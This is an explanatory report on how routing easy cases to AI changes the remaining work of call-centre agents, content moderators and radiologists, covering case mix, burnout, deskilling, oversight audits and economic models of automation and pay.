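# What automation leaves for human workers when AI takes the easy cases

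## How AI divides the work and what people are left with

Companies and hospitals increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) handle the simplest cases and leave the rest to people. A chatbot tells a customer her bank balance, a classifier deletes a plainly forbidden video, and an image-reading program reports a clear chest X-ray as normal. This division changes the workers' case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, angry or distressing cases in their queue. People in these trades disagree about whether the change is for the worse, and about how it affects workers' health, skill and ability to catch the software's mistakes.

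Before a bank introduces a chatbot, an agent on its phone line might reset a password, read out a balance and move an appointment, then spend twenty minutes with a widower who cannot get into his late wife's account, then reset another password. A year later, the chatbot handles the passwords, balances and appointments, requests that an industry analyst called "the easy stuff" in Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI*. The agent now goes from a caller like the widower to a disputed payment to a man who has already spent ten minutes arguing with the bot.

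ICMI, a trade body for contact centres, says in *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving* that short calls used to give agents "cognitive breathing room" between difficult ones. A Deloitte consultant told the trade publication Customer Experience Dive that some agents now get "edge case after edge case after edge case", though he was talking about extreme examples. ICMI also reports more stress and faster resignations at centres that have automated, but gives no figures comparing them with other centres. The mechanism is plausible and comes from people who know the work, but the size of the effect is unclear.

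### Three ways of dividing the cases

What people are left with depends largely on routing, the rule or model that decides whether a case goes to AI or to a person. The simplest kind sorts cases by type in advance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied one such rule on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. Alibaba labelled a customer's chat AI-eligible if it concerned a standardised issue and AI-ineligible otherwise. Only 5.8 percent of the 680,676 chats in the study, from August 2024, were AI-eligible, so even automating all of them perfectly would have barely changed the human queue.

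In content moderation, TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes lists of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, which let the company block copies without a new human decision. In radiology, a hospital might have radiologists, rather than AI, read every chest X-ray of a patient recovering from surgery. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers of these X-rays have to tell expected changes from urgent ones.

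Other systems sort cases by the model's confidence. The model scores each case, and the software acts alone if the score passes a threshold set by whoever runs it. A person decides the rest. A chatbot, for example, might answer only when its score for what the customer wants is very high. TikTok removes a video automatically when its systems have high confidence of a violation, and sends other suspected violations to moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives bullying as a typical doubtful case in *How review teams work*, because the meaning of a post often depends on how two people know each other.

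*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that over 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, which makes them well suited to this method. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a simulation with a cutoff score set in advance so that software would clear about half of all examinations without a human reader.

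The threshold also determines how many easy cases stay with people. To make an AI safe enough to report normal chest X-rays alone, researchers have set it to catch more than 99 percent of abnormal ones. Nash and colleagues report that at this setting it recognises only 28 to 67 percent of normal ones. Out of 1,000 normal X-rays, 330 to 720 therefore still go to radiologists, who keep many easy cases to break up the harder ones.

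Escalation happens after the AI has started on a case and run into trouble. On Taobao, a monitoring algorithm handed over chats that were going wrong, and human supervisors could also step in unprompted. The AI took on 11,069 chats, all of which Alibaba had selected beforehand as standard, and finished only 35 percent of them alone. The algorithm handed over 44.1 percent because the problem was beyond the AI's abilities and 8.6 percent because the customer showed frustration or doubt. Supervisors took over the other 12.3 percent on their own judgement.

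In moderation, the nearest equivalent is an appeal. When a user objects to a removal, TikTok sends the objection to a human moderator. For scans, Nash and colleagues sketch a workflow in which clinicians can ask a radiologist to review an X-ray. Many workplaces will use more than one of these methods, as Alibaba did, and workers can notice the difference because an escalated case, unlike one the company sorted in advance, has already been handled before it reaches them.

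### Harder cases, angrier customers, fewer colleagues

A call-centre agent who says the job has got worse may be describing any of three changes. The first is concentration, where hard or abusive cases make up a larger share of the work because the easier ones have gone. Those callers would have rung anyway, but the agent now speaks to more of them in an hour. The second is added frustration, where failed automation angers callers before they reach a person. The third is staff cuts, which increase the workload of everyone who stays, whatever the mix of cases.

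A Korean bank agent with eight years' experience, identified by the pseudonym Kim Ji-hyun in The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026), said customers had become more frustrated since call centres began giving routine inquiries to AI about three years earlier. Some are already shouting when they reach her after struggling through automated menus, and they are slow to hang up because they fear never reaching a person again. She estimated that customers show irritation about three times as often as they did before the change.

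Some of that tripling could come from the bot removing calm callers. If 10 callers in 100 were irritable before and the bot takes 60 of the calm ones, 10 of the remaining 40 are irritable. The share rises from 10 to 25 percent, although nobody is angrier. To the agent, this feels much like callers getting angrier, although complaints about the bot itself are a clue that it has provoked them. Some evidence suggests that bots do provoke people. In a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells customer-service AI, more than half admitted trying to get round a chatbot. Of those, 43.9 percent had resorted to yelling "human" or "person", as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*. But people who yell at a bot may not yell at the agent who answers next.

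Managers decide how many workers to keep, and they can misjudge it. ICMI criticises planners who cut headcount in step with call volume without allowing for the greater length of the calls that remain. TikTok has cut moderators in a global restructuring while claiming that automation already makes over 85 percent of its takedowns, according to EMARKETER. The job may get worse for the remaining moderators even if the mix of videos has not changed.

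The three changes also need different remedies. A better chatbot reduces added frustration but probably increases concentration, because it handles even more of the easy calls. Hiring more people reduces each worker's load but doesn't change the mix of calls.

### Easy for AI, mild for a person

In contact centres AI takes mostly the pleasant cases, but in content moderation it also takes some of the most distressing ones. A gruesome video that has circulated before is easy for software to recognise and horrible for a person to watch. TikTok reports that its moderators removed 60 percent fewer videos for shocking and graphic content over the course of 2024, as its technology took on more of them. This is the company's own figure, and a total for all moderators cannot show how much any one of them watched, but the change is in the opposite direction from the one in contact centres. PYMNTS's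 *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* quotes a Meta blog post that also names "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better suited to technology.

Conversely, some cases that are hard for software are easy for people and don't distress them. Meta (2022) gives the example of a false public-health headline, a screenshot of it, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. People easily see the difference, but software struggles to.

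Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, and too much of it on low-severity or harmless ones. Meta now ranks content for review by severity, by how fast it is spreading and by how likely it is to break the rules, and its reviewers focus more on severe, viral and novel content. So familiar gore leaves the queue while new and serious material moves to the front. Without a record of what reviewers see, it is hard to say whether the material is now milder or more severe overall.

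The division of work between AI and people also changes over time. Alibaba's AI could take fewer than a tenth of chats in August 2024. By March 2026, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta was planning to switch to AI-first enforcement wherever a new system consistently beat its existing ones in tests. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Sometimes the division has to change because the cases do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried out Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, the incoming scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration.

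New kinds of cases also appear, so any study of the remaining work describes one system at one date. In late 2026, for example, Kim began to get calls from customers' own AI assistants, about one a week at first and two or three a day within two weeks. Because an assistant cannot pass the bank's identity check for its user, she sometimes has to call the user herself.

### Removing cases and assisting with them

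Much of the research that people cite on this subject is about assistance rather than removal. In removal, AI closes some cases and no person handles them. In assistance, a person still handles every case while AI drafts a reply or marks a suspicious patch on a scan. Assistance may change how fast or how well people work, but they still handle the easy cases.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany. The software tagged 56.7 percent of their examinations as normal, but radiologists still read those scans, spending a median of 16 seconds on them, against 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for scans the software judged highly suspicious. In the Córdoba trial, by contrast, nobody read the scans that AI classed as low-risk, and radiologists' workload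 was 63.6 percent lower, according to the abstract that the French cancer agency, the Institut national du cancer, reproduced in 2026.

Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned over 100,000 women, falls between the two. ecancer reports that AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. At least one person read every scan, but high-risk scans made up a larger share of the readings, which is a mild form of concentration. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI assistance in breast screening and colonoscopy, but that evidence has little bearing on radiologists who no longer see normal scans.

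Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish customer service tools that support a worker from systems that deal with the customer directly. Evidence about a tool that helps agents type faster does not show how the bank agent copes when a system handles her password calls.

### Burnout, emotional labour, deskilling and oversight

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress and has three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy. WHO does not class it as a medical condition.

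Researchers usually measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire whose definition of burnout closely matches WHO's, as Bianchi and Schonfeld (2023) note in *Examining the evidence base for burnout*. One version has 16 items, five on exhaustion, five on cynicism and six on efficacy, each answered on a scale from "never" to "every day". Each dimension gets its own score. Csordás, Dorner and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hungarian adaptation of the work-related Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* that the inventory has no single total and no clinically validated cut-off. So when a headline gives the percentage of a workforce that is burned out, someone had to choose the cut-off. For example, the Swedish study *Burnout among school teachers* counted exhaustion as high when at least three of its five items applied once a week or more.

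The newer Burnout Assessment Tool adds loss of emotional control and trouble thinking clearly. Researchers have set cut-offs for its total score by comparing healthy people with people diagnosed with burnout. Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld (2024) report in *Burnout* that meta-analyses find job stressors predict burnout only weakly, whichever questionnaire is used, so the cases in a worker's queue could become much more unpleasant with little change in burnout scores.

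Emotional labour means managing one's own displayed feelings, and often the customer's feelings, as part of the job. An agent does this when she keeps her voice level while a caller swears at her. This demand can lead to burnout.

Deskilling is the loss of a worker's unaided ability through lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this danger in 1983 for the operators of automated plants. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who seldom see a normal film will gradually change what they consider normal. They also worry that trainees may never learn to recognise a normal film, though this would be a failure to gain a skill rather than deskilling in the strict sense.

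Human oversight covers two tasks that people often treat as one. One is catching the AI's errors in cases that reach a person, such as a wrong answer in a chat that a supervisor takes over. The other is finding errors in cases the AI closed alone, which workers don't normally see. Nash and colleagues point out that when radiologists stop reading normal films, the usual audits of discrepancies between reports stop too. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films the AI has cleared.

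The German mammography data indicate how big such a sample would have to be. In the AI-supported group, further checks found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the software had tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. A radiologist who reread 1,000 such scans would most likely find no cancers.

### What each kind of evidence could establish

Economic models can show under which assumptions removing easy cases makes the remaining job harder and under which it only makes the job smaller, but they can't show that any real workplace meets those assumptions. Psychology experiments isolate a single factor, such as how rarely a target appears, and reader studies do something similar with trained people and real images. Both can establish that changing the mix of cases alters accuracy under test conditions, but neither reproduces months on the job.

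Field experiments come closer to showing how AI affects workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to supervise the AI or to carry on without it, so differences in speed or customer ratings between the two groups can be attributed to the AI. But the AI ran for 17 days, which is too short to study burnout, since burnout by definition comes from chronic stress. Clinical trials last longer but mostly study patients. MASAI randomised women, so it can show how many cancers each method finds but not how each method affects radiologists' health. The German study was not randomised, and radiologists typically read scans for both groups, so it can't compare the health of radiologists who used AI with that of those who didn't.

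Before-and-after studies can track the same people's skill as AI arrives, but they can isolate AI's effect only if nothing else changed, and an employer who brings in AI may well be cutting staff in the same year. Surveys can show how many workers feel worse, but seldom why. Operating records would show the case mix directly, but companies hold them and choose what to publish. Testimony is most useful for finding things that nobody thought to measure, though it is weak on numbers. Kim's count of the calls she gets from customers' software covers something few questionnaires would have included, but it cannot show how many other agents get such calls.

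## Economic models of the remaining work

When AI takes the easy cases, people's workload usually shrinks by less than their number of cases, because the cases they keep take longer. The share of the old labour that remains is:

*share of cases kept × (average time per kept case ÷ old average time) + review and rework*

Review is the time people spend checking the AI's work, and rework is the time they spend repairing it, both measured as shares of the old workload.

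### How much work is left

Suppose a call centre gets 100,000 calls a month. Of these, 60,000 are easy and take four minutes each, and 40,000 are hard and take ten, so the average call lasts 6.4 minutes. A chatbot then takes over all the easy calls. The agents keep 40 percent of the calls, but their average call is 1.56 times as long as before, so they keep 62.5 percent of the call time. A manager who cut staff by 60 percent, to match the fall in calls, would have 4,267 hours of agents' time for 6,667 hours of calls.

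Checking and correcting the chatbot's work also takes staff time. If staff check a tenth of its calls, at two minutes each, that adds 1.9 percent of the old workload. If one chatbot customer in 20 calls back about a request the chatbot mishandled, and each takes 12 minutes to fix, repairs add another 5.6 percent. With both included, people keep 70 percent of the old hours.

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, applies a fuller version of this arithmetic to the staff who vet a company's software projects for security, contracts and cost. If software can't settle 20 percent of cases, and those cases used to take twice the average time, they accounted for 40 percent of the labour. If they also take 50 percent longer after automation, they alone require 60 percent of the original hours. In Canale's hypothetical organisation with 140 full-time staff, software takes about three-quarters of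 the cases. Depending on how long the exceptions take and how much checking, repair and upkeep the software needs, the organisation then requires between 44 and 169 staff, and the higher figure is 29 more than before automation.

Upkeep matters most where there are few cases. In another of Canale's invented examples, 66 hours of monthly support barely matter to a team with 95 reviews a month, but for a type of review that comes in only five times a month, they help raise the total work by 45 percent. These calculations use made-up inputs, so they show what an employer would have to measure. A high automation rate isn't enough to work out how many people the employer needs.

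### Abuse per call and abuse per hour

Suppose callers to the same call centre are abusive in 1 percent of easy calls and 8 percent of hard ones. This example ignores review and rework. The last column of the table adds a chatbot that fails often enough to anger callers before they reach an agent, which raises the rate on hard calls to 12 percent.

| Invented call centre, one month | Before the chatbot | Easy calls removed | Easy calls removed, and failed automation angers callers |
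|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that people answer | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Hours on calls | 10,667 | 6,667 | 6,667 |
| Abusive calls | 3,800 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Abusive calls per 100 calls | 3.8 | 8 | 12 |
| Abusive calls per working hour | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

When AI takes the easy calls, abuse per call more than doubles, but abuse per hour rises by only about a third. This is because the remaining calls are longer, so an agent handles six an hour instead of 9.4. Over eight hours on the phone, she goes from about three abusive calls to about four, or nearly six if the chatbot also makes callers angry. With these numbers, the added frustration raises abuse per hour twice as much as the concentration of hard calls does, though other numbers would give a different ratio.

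Abuse per call and abuse per hour can even move in opposite directions. In the example, hard calls are eight times as likely to be abusive as easy ones and two and a half times as long. If hard calls were only twice as likely to be abusive, at 2 percent, removing the easy calls would raise abuse from 1.4 to 2 percent of calls but cut it from 0.13 to 0.12 incidents an hour. Removing easy calls raises abuse per hour only if hard calls contain more abuse per minute than easy ones. An agent could therefore be right that a larger share of her callers are abusive, even if she now meets fewer abusive callers in a shift. Agents may answer a survey question about "your calls" differently from one about "your day".

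Even when callers are no angrier, whether agents meet more or less abuse per hour can also depend on how many agents the employer keeps. In the middle column, abusive calls fall from 3,800 to 3,200 because the chatbot takes 600 of them. If the centre kept all its agents and gave them longer gaps between calls, each would meet 0.30 abusive callers per paid hour, fewer than before the chatbot.

None of these figures measures the loss of the easy calls, which filled three hours of an agent's eight-hour day before the chatbot took them all. If she wears out because she no longer gets a break, counting insults will understate the change. Only operating records can show how long real calls take and how much longer they become after automation.

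### Whether harder work pays better

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that whether harder remaining work pays more depends on which tasks the machine takes. They open by comparing two kinds of American clerk that lost routine work to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

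This is because computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with problems that need training to solve, whereas inventory clerks lost the more skilled parts of their job, such as computing prices, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

Autor and Thompson model an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A worker must be able to do every task in the bundle that machines don't do, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation. If automation removes easier tasks, each worker spends more time on the hard ones and produces more, and pay rises. If it removes the hardest task, people who couldn't do the job before can now enter, and their arrival lowers pay.

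In the formal version, automation takes over tasks in order, from the less expert to the more expert. Pay in an occupation rises as automation approaches the occupation's hardest task, then drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work when that task is automated. The bank agent's pay would rise when a bot starts resetting passwords, then fall sharply when a later bot also settles disputed payments.

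To test the model, they measured expertise across hundreds of jobs using the wording of official job descriptions. They assume that people use a specialist's word only when plain words would take too long, so they count a word as expert if it is rare and its subject is easy to guess. "Elasticity" counts because it usually means the subject is economics, whereas "pernicious" is also rare but doesn't count because it appears in all kinds of writing. A task's score is the average for the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

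The method is crude. It rates "mop" as a fairly expert word because it is uncommon in print, so Autor and Thompson correct the scores with a list of words that ten-year-olds know. Executives score too low because their descriptions are full of phrases like "improve efficiency". Even so, the measure alone accounts for nearly half the variation in average pay across occupations in 2018.

They then compared the US government's task lists for 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks by meaning because the two lists word the same task differently. They sorted the tasks into removed, retained and added. For file clerks, for example, operating keypunch machines was a removed task. Across 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise went with an 18 percent rise in pay. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5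 percent fewer jobs over a decade. In occupations that lost inexpert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall relative to other occupations. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks of any kind also tended to lose jobs.

Autor and Thompson's study is the best evidence that losing the easy part of a job can raise the pay of those who stay, but it applies only loosely to call centres. They study tasks, whereas a chatbot takes over some of the cases within a task. A job description that reads "answers customers' questions" stays the same even if a bot handles the questions about passwords. Average pay in an occupation can also rise because better-qualified people replace the old staff, and the data aren't precise enough to separate that effect from raises for people already in the job.

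Autor and Thompson test cause and effect by using the routine tasks that each occupation had in 1977 to predict how computers would change its expertise. Pay moved as their model predicts, but employment clearly did so only after they dropped four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators. They also had to omit bank tellers, because every task on the tellers' list counted as routine, which left nothing to score. These omissions leave a gap in the test, because telephone operators and bank tellers are two of the occupations most like work on a bank's phone line.

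The model also assumes that when workers in an occupation become more productive, customers buy much more of what they produce. That seems doubtful for customer service, since few people will call their bank more often because the calls are cheaper to answer. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that limited demand could also explain why there are fewer accounting clerks.

### Whether anger counts as expertise

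Autor and Thompson treat a task as expert if it requires training or certification, and they give greeting customers as an example of one that doesn't. By this definition, handling a disputed payment takes expertise because the agent must know the bank's rules, but putting up with a customer who is screaming about his password does not. They grant that non-expert tasks draw on sophisticated human abilities that machines still struggle to match. But most adults have these abilities, so an employer can easily replace the worker.

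By that reasoning, workers would get no raise if their callers became angrier but the problems became no more technical. One could object that calming a furious caller is a skill that takes practice and that some people never learn. If few applicants had it, employers would have to pay for it as they do for other scarce skills. The word-based measure would probably miss this, because "calm angry customers" contains no rare words.

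An older argument for extra pay is based on working conditions rather than skill. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that wages vary with the hardship and dirtiness of the work, and that a blacksmith seldom earns as much as a coal miner. Economists call the extra money a compensating differential. Autor and Thompson cite Smith when they discuss miners, who earn more than farmers although their tasks score lower on expertise.

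Abuse can raise pay in this way only if workers know how bad the job is and can go elsewhere. Someone who joined a call centre before the chatbot arrived agreed to a different job. She can leave, and the faster resignations that ICMI describes would cost her employer money. But if other call centres nearby are also automating and cutting staff, leaving is a weak threat. The effect Smith described seems more likely to raise pay for new recruits, who can ask what the calls are like, than for the people already on the phones.

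### Up to the exceptions, or back to routine

In many workplaces, people pass cases they can't solve to someone more knowledgeable. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) builds on the economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model to study how AI affects such a hierarchy. In their version, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Each problem has a difficulty on the same scale, but nobody can see how difficult it is in advance. A person solves a problem if her knowledge is at least as great as its difficulty. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who try every problem first, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help with the problems workers can't solve.

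Each request for help takes up some of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. If a request takes half as long as a whole job, and workers can solve 60 percent of problems alone, one solver can support five workers. If the workers can solve 80 percent, she can support ten. Better workers use less of the solver's time, so they end up with the best solvers.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI is a supply of identical software agents that can work alone. They call the AI basic if it knows about as much as the people who were workers before it came. Basic AI does routine work cheaply, which lowers pay for that work and raises demand for people who can solve what the AI can't. The most knowledgeable of the former workers therefore become solvers. This case most resembles a bank with a chatbot, and it fits the complaint that people now get only exceptions.

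The best solvers switch to supporting the AI, so the remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable colleagues and solve fewer of their problems. Unless the AI's knowledge is near the top of the workers' range, the least knowledgeable people earn less. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their knowledge to a large volume of cheap AI work.

Advanced AI, which knows as much as the former solvers, pushes people in the opposite direction. Expert help becomes cheap and the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work, so a senior agent who handles only exceptions this year may not do so for long. The AI helps the least knowledgeable workers, so people at the bottom gain as well as people at the top. The losers are in between, and they always include anyone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's. Whether an AI counts as basic or advanced also depends on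 what the local workforce knows, and Ide and Talamàs note that the same system could move people into problem solving in a rich economy and into routine work in a developing one.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, even a very capable AI leaves some routine work to people because there is always more work than people and machines can do together, so everyone is worth employing at something. They also consider what happens when computing power exceeds the available work. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed. A call centre may be closer to this second case, because it can't answer more calls than its customers make.

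In the model, AI that can only advise, and cannot take on cases, helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. The economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI, however. Studies in which an AI assistant helps weak performers catch up are therefore poor evidence of how a chatbot that takes their calls would affect them.

The model leaves out burnout and confident AI errors, which both matter a great deal here. In the model, an hour of exceptions takes a solver no more effort than an hour of routine work, so nobody can burn out. The AI either solves a problem or passes it on, so it never gives a wrong answer with confidence.

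*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) models an AI whose mistakes look like correct answers. Someone therefore has to check its output, and people can check only what they understand. In the model, a firm that automates its workers' tasks does best to hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can catch errors without constantly asking the experts. Part of their job is to check the AI's output, which requires much of the knowledge that the AI was supposed to replace. A firm that uses AI to assist its workers can hire less knowledgeable ones.

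### When AI and people find different things hard

In that hierarchy every problem has a single level of difficulty, so whatever the AI fails at is also harder than average for a person. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) instead gives problems two kinds of difficulty, and the AI handles one better than people do and the other worse. Each attempt takes the same amount of time, whoever makes it. The AI tries first and passes on whatever it can't solve.

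Their proof includes a numerical example. Of every 100 problems, 10 are solvable by both the person and the AI, 30 only by the AI, 20 only by the person and 40 by neither. Working alone on a random selection, the person would solve 30 percent. When the AI goes first, it removes 40 problems and leaves her 60, of which she solves 20, or 33 percent. Her cases become slightly easier because she could have solved only 10 of the 40 problems the AI removed. If the AI could solve only 20 of the 30 problems that she can, and nothing else, she would see 80 problems and solve 10 of them, or 12.5 percent.

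The "easy cases" that AI takes may be easy for people or easy for software. Removing cases that are easy for people leaves harder work, while removing those that are easy for software could leave work that is harder or easier. Content moderation has examples of easier remaining work, such as the near-identical health headlines that Meta describes.

The same reasoning applies as the AI improves. Suppose it gets better at its weak side and learns to solve 24 of the 40 problems that nobody could solve and 8 of the 20 that only the person could. She now sees 28 problems and solves 12, or 43 percent. She spends a smaller share of her time on problems she can't solve, and in the model her pay goes up. A company that compared the AI alone with the AI plus people would see the human contribution fall from 20 problems in 100 to 12, and might wrongly conclude that an hour of her time had become less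 valuable.

This result depends on the person having to start from scratch. If she can fully combine her knowledge with the AI's, they can solve many problems together that neither could solve alone. When the AI improves on its weak side and learns to solve those problems by itself, she is no longer useful for them, and her pay falls. Most workplaces are probably somewhere in between. An agent can build on a chatbot's work when it hands over a clear record of what it has established, but not when it transfers an angry customer with no explanation.

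How hard a case is on the person handling it depends only partly on how likely she is to solve it. A customer service agent can solve a problem and still get shouted at for 20 minutes. But calls she has no power to resolve, such as requests for a refund that the bank's policy forbids, are likely to be among the more unpleasant ones. An AI that could settle them to the customer's satisfaction would make her work more pleasant as well as increase her output.

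### Exceptions at a bank

Automation left exceptions for people to handle long before chatbots. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied a large American bank that replaced the handling of paper cheques with digital images. The Boston Fed's shorter account of the same case, *Upstairs Downstairs* (2002), gives the bank the pseudonym Cabot Bank. In 1998 the bank was one of the 20 biggest in the country, and its daily volume of cheques had grown from 1 million in 1988 to 2.8 million.

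The new technology reached two departments of the bank. Autor and colleagues report that in the downstairs department, where clerks processed ordinary deposits, computers took over core tasks from workers with a high-school education, and the remaining jobs became more specialised. Clerks upstairs dealt with exceptions, which are cheques that a bank can't simply pay, for instance because the account is overdrawn. Managers there combined linked tasks into more complex jobs, and the bank's need for particular skills rose.

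The same group of managers oversaw both floors. The American Prospect (2003) describes the two arrangements as a choice, with the old tradition of narrow tasks downstairs and a reorganisation around problem-solving upstairs. Choice was probably not the only factor, since exceptions may suit broader jobs better than deposits do, and Autor and colleagues add that regulation can shape the short-term effects of new technology. The evidence also comes from a single bank, and a more complex job can be more interesting or more exhausting. Still, the case shows that automation can remove the routine part of the work without determining what the rest of the job will be like.

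Autor and Thompson take the bundle of tasks in an occupation as given, but at Cabot Bank managers decided which tasks to combine into each job. A call-centre manager has similar choices. She can have one agent handle a disputed payment from start to finish, or give each step to a different agent. She can also keep some easy calls for agents instead of sending them to the chatbot. In the invented call centre, leaving 10,000 of the 60,000 easy calls with people would add 667 hours a month to the remaining workload, an increase of a tenth, and would give each agent about 44 minutes of easy calls in an eight-hour day.

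## What psychology and human factors research predict

A call-centre manager who leaves each agent 44 minutes of easy calls a day gives up some savings in the hope that her staff will cope better with the rest. She can work out the cost from call records, but she needs psychology to predict whether the agents will benefit. Long before chatbots, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, warned that partial automation can erode workers' skills. Research on stress at work is more divided, and supports predictions of both greater exhaustion and more satisfying jobs.

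### The tasks nobody could automate

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who saw human operators as unreliable might try to eliminate them, but still left them the tasks he couldn't think how to automate. Those tasks could be an arbitrary collection, and the operators might get little support in doing them. The operators had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed.

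An experienced operator who needs to change a plant's output makes a few smooth adjustments. One who has mostly been watching a screen may overshoot, correct too far, and then not know whether the plant is faulty or his own adjustment was wrong. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Long periods of monitoring also make them worse at diagnosing faults, because people recall knowledge less easily the less they use it, and they build it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

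Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the plant uses a computer because it decides better and faster than people, the operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

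As one remedy, she suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was not feasible. She added that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

### From control room to queue

Some of this argument depends on the plant running continuously. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that. A bank agent who picks up a new call has missed nothing, because the case starts with the call, but an agent who takes over a chat halfway through has to find out what the chatbot has already told the customer. This part of the argument therefore applies to escalation and hardly at all to cases the employer sorts in advance.

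The vigilance problem applies to a supervisor who watches an AI handle chats, or to a moderator who samples its closed decisions and finds most of them correct. Bainbridge called the plant operator's job "very boring but very responsible". A phone agent who gets one exception after another is unlikely to be bored, so Bainbridge's paper only weakly supports the claim that the remaining cases exhaust people.

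Loss of practice is the finding that carries over best from industrial plants to customer service, though it affects different skills there. A plant operator may get very little practice between emergencies, but an agent who handles only exceptions practises them all day, so her skill at them should hold up or improve. She will get slower at routine tasks such as resetting passwords, which matters when the chatbot is down, and new recruits will no longer have simple calls to learn on.

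Bainbridge also wrote that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. This seems most likely when both parts draw on the same skill, as when a radiologist judges a suspicious film against her memory of normal ones. It seems less likely that a customer service agent would get worse at handling disputed payments because a bot resets passwords.

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* to see what might apply to office work. Most of this research concerns physical control of complex systems, often in emergencies, so they warn against applying it directly. They find it plausible that office workers also lose skill, but they offer only propositions for others to test. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite evidence that cockpit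 automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact and does more damage to their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If so, desk workers are at greater risk of losing skill than Bainbridge's example of the clumsy operator suggests.

### Hostile customers and exhaustion

Psychologists often study burnout with the job demands-resources model. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as time pressure or a shouting customer. Resources are whatever helps the worker meet demands, reach goals or learn, such as autonomy or a helpful supervisor. In the model, high demands lead to exhaustion and a lack of resources leads to disengagement, but resources can also reduce the effect of demands. Harder calls therefore needn't burn out agents who also get more time and more authority to settle them.

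The review in *The Role of Job Demands–Resources (JDR)* concludes that contact with customers did not by itself increase burnout, but workers were worse off when customers were negative or aggressive. It cites a study of 198 call-centre employees in which burnout rose with the frequency of customer aggression and with how stressful employees found it. The usual explanation is emotional labour, which drains a limited stock of emotional resources, according to *Customer Mistreatment and Venting to Conversational AI*.

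*Customer Service Stress* (Arvan, Dreibelbis and Spector, 2019) combined 72 studies with 20,701 participants and found that rude and abusive treatment by customers was associated with emotional exhaustion, job dissatisfaction and thoughts of quitting. *A meta-analysis of the impact of customer mistreatment on service employees* (Wu, Groth and colleagues, 2023) combined 135 samples with 47,964 participants and also linked mistreatment to lower job performance and more surface acting, or faking emotions. The link with performance varied with how employees delivered the service, so an average across services may not apply to phone service.

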